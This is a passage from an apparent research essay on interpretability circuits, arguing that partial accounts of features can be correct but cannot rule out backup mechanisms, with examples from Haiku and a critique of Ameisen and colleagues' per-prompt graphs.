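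On this view, an account of a feature shouldn't aim to be complete. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a full account would be far larger, too large for anyone to read. A small finding can also be correct by itself. The experiments on the French antonym showed that "opposite" features help direct attention in Haiku, which remains true even though we don't know how the heads turn "small" into "large".

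A partial account can show that one thing contributes to another, but not that nothing else does. Many of the proposed uses of interpretability require ruling out other contributors. To disable a behaviour, we need to know that no backup will take over. To rely on a monitor, we need to know that the model can't reach the same result without the feature we are watching. The OR gate is the simplest case where a circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly and we would still draw the wrong conclusion from it on both points.

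Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should ultimately produce interpretable units and connections that are valid across all inputs. They say their own graphs fall short of this goal because each is valid only for one prompt.

The reply seems right to us only for claims that rule something out, and even these don't require a complete account of the whole model. If researchers claim that a head carrying the tag from "Captain" contributes to the officer feature, they only need to remove that head and see the feature weaken. If they claim that removing the head will stop the model from recognising officers, they also have to show that no other head or MLP neuron can replace it on any kind of text the claim covers.
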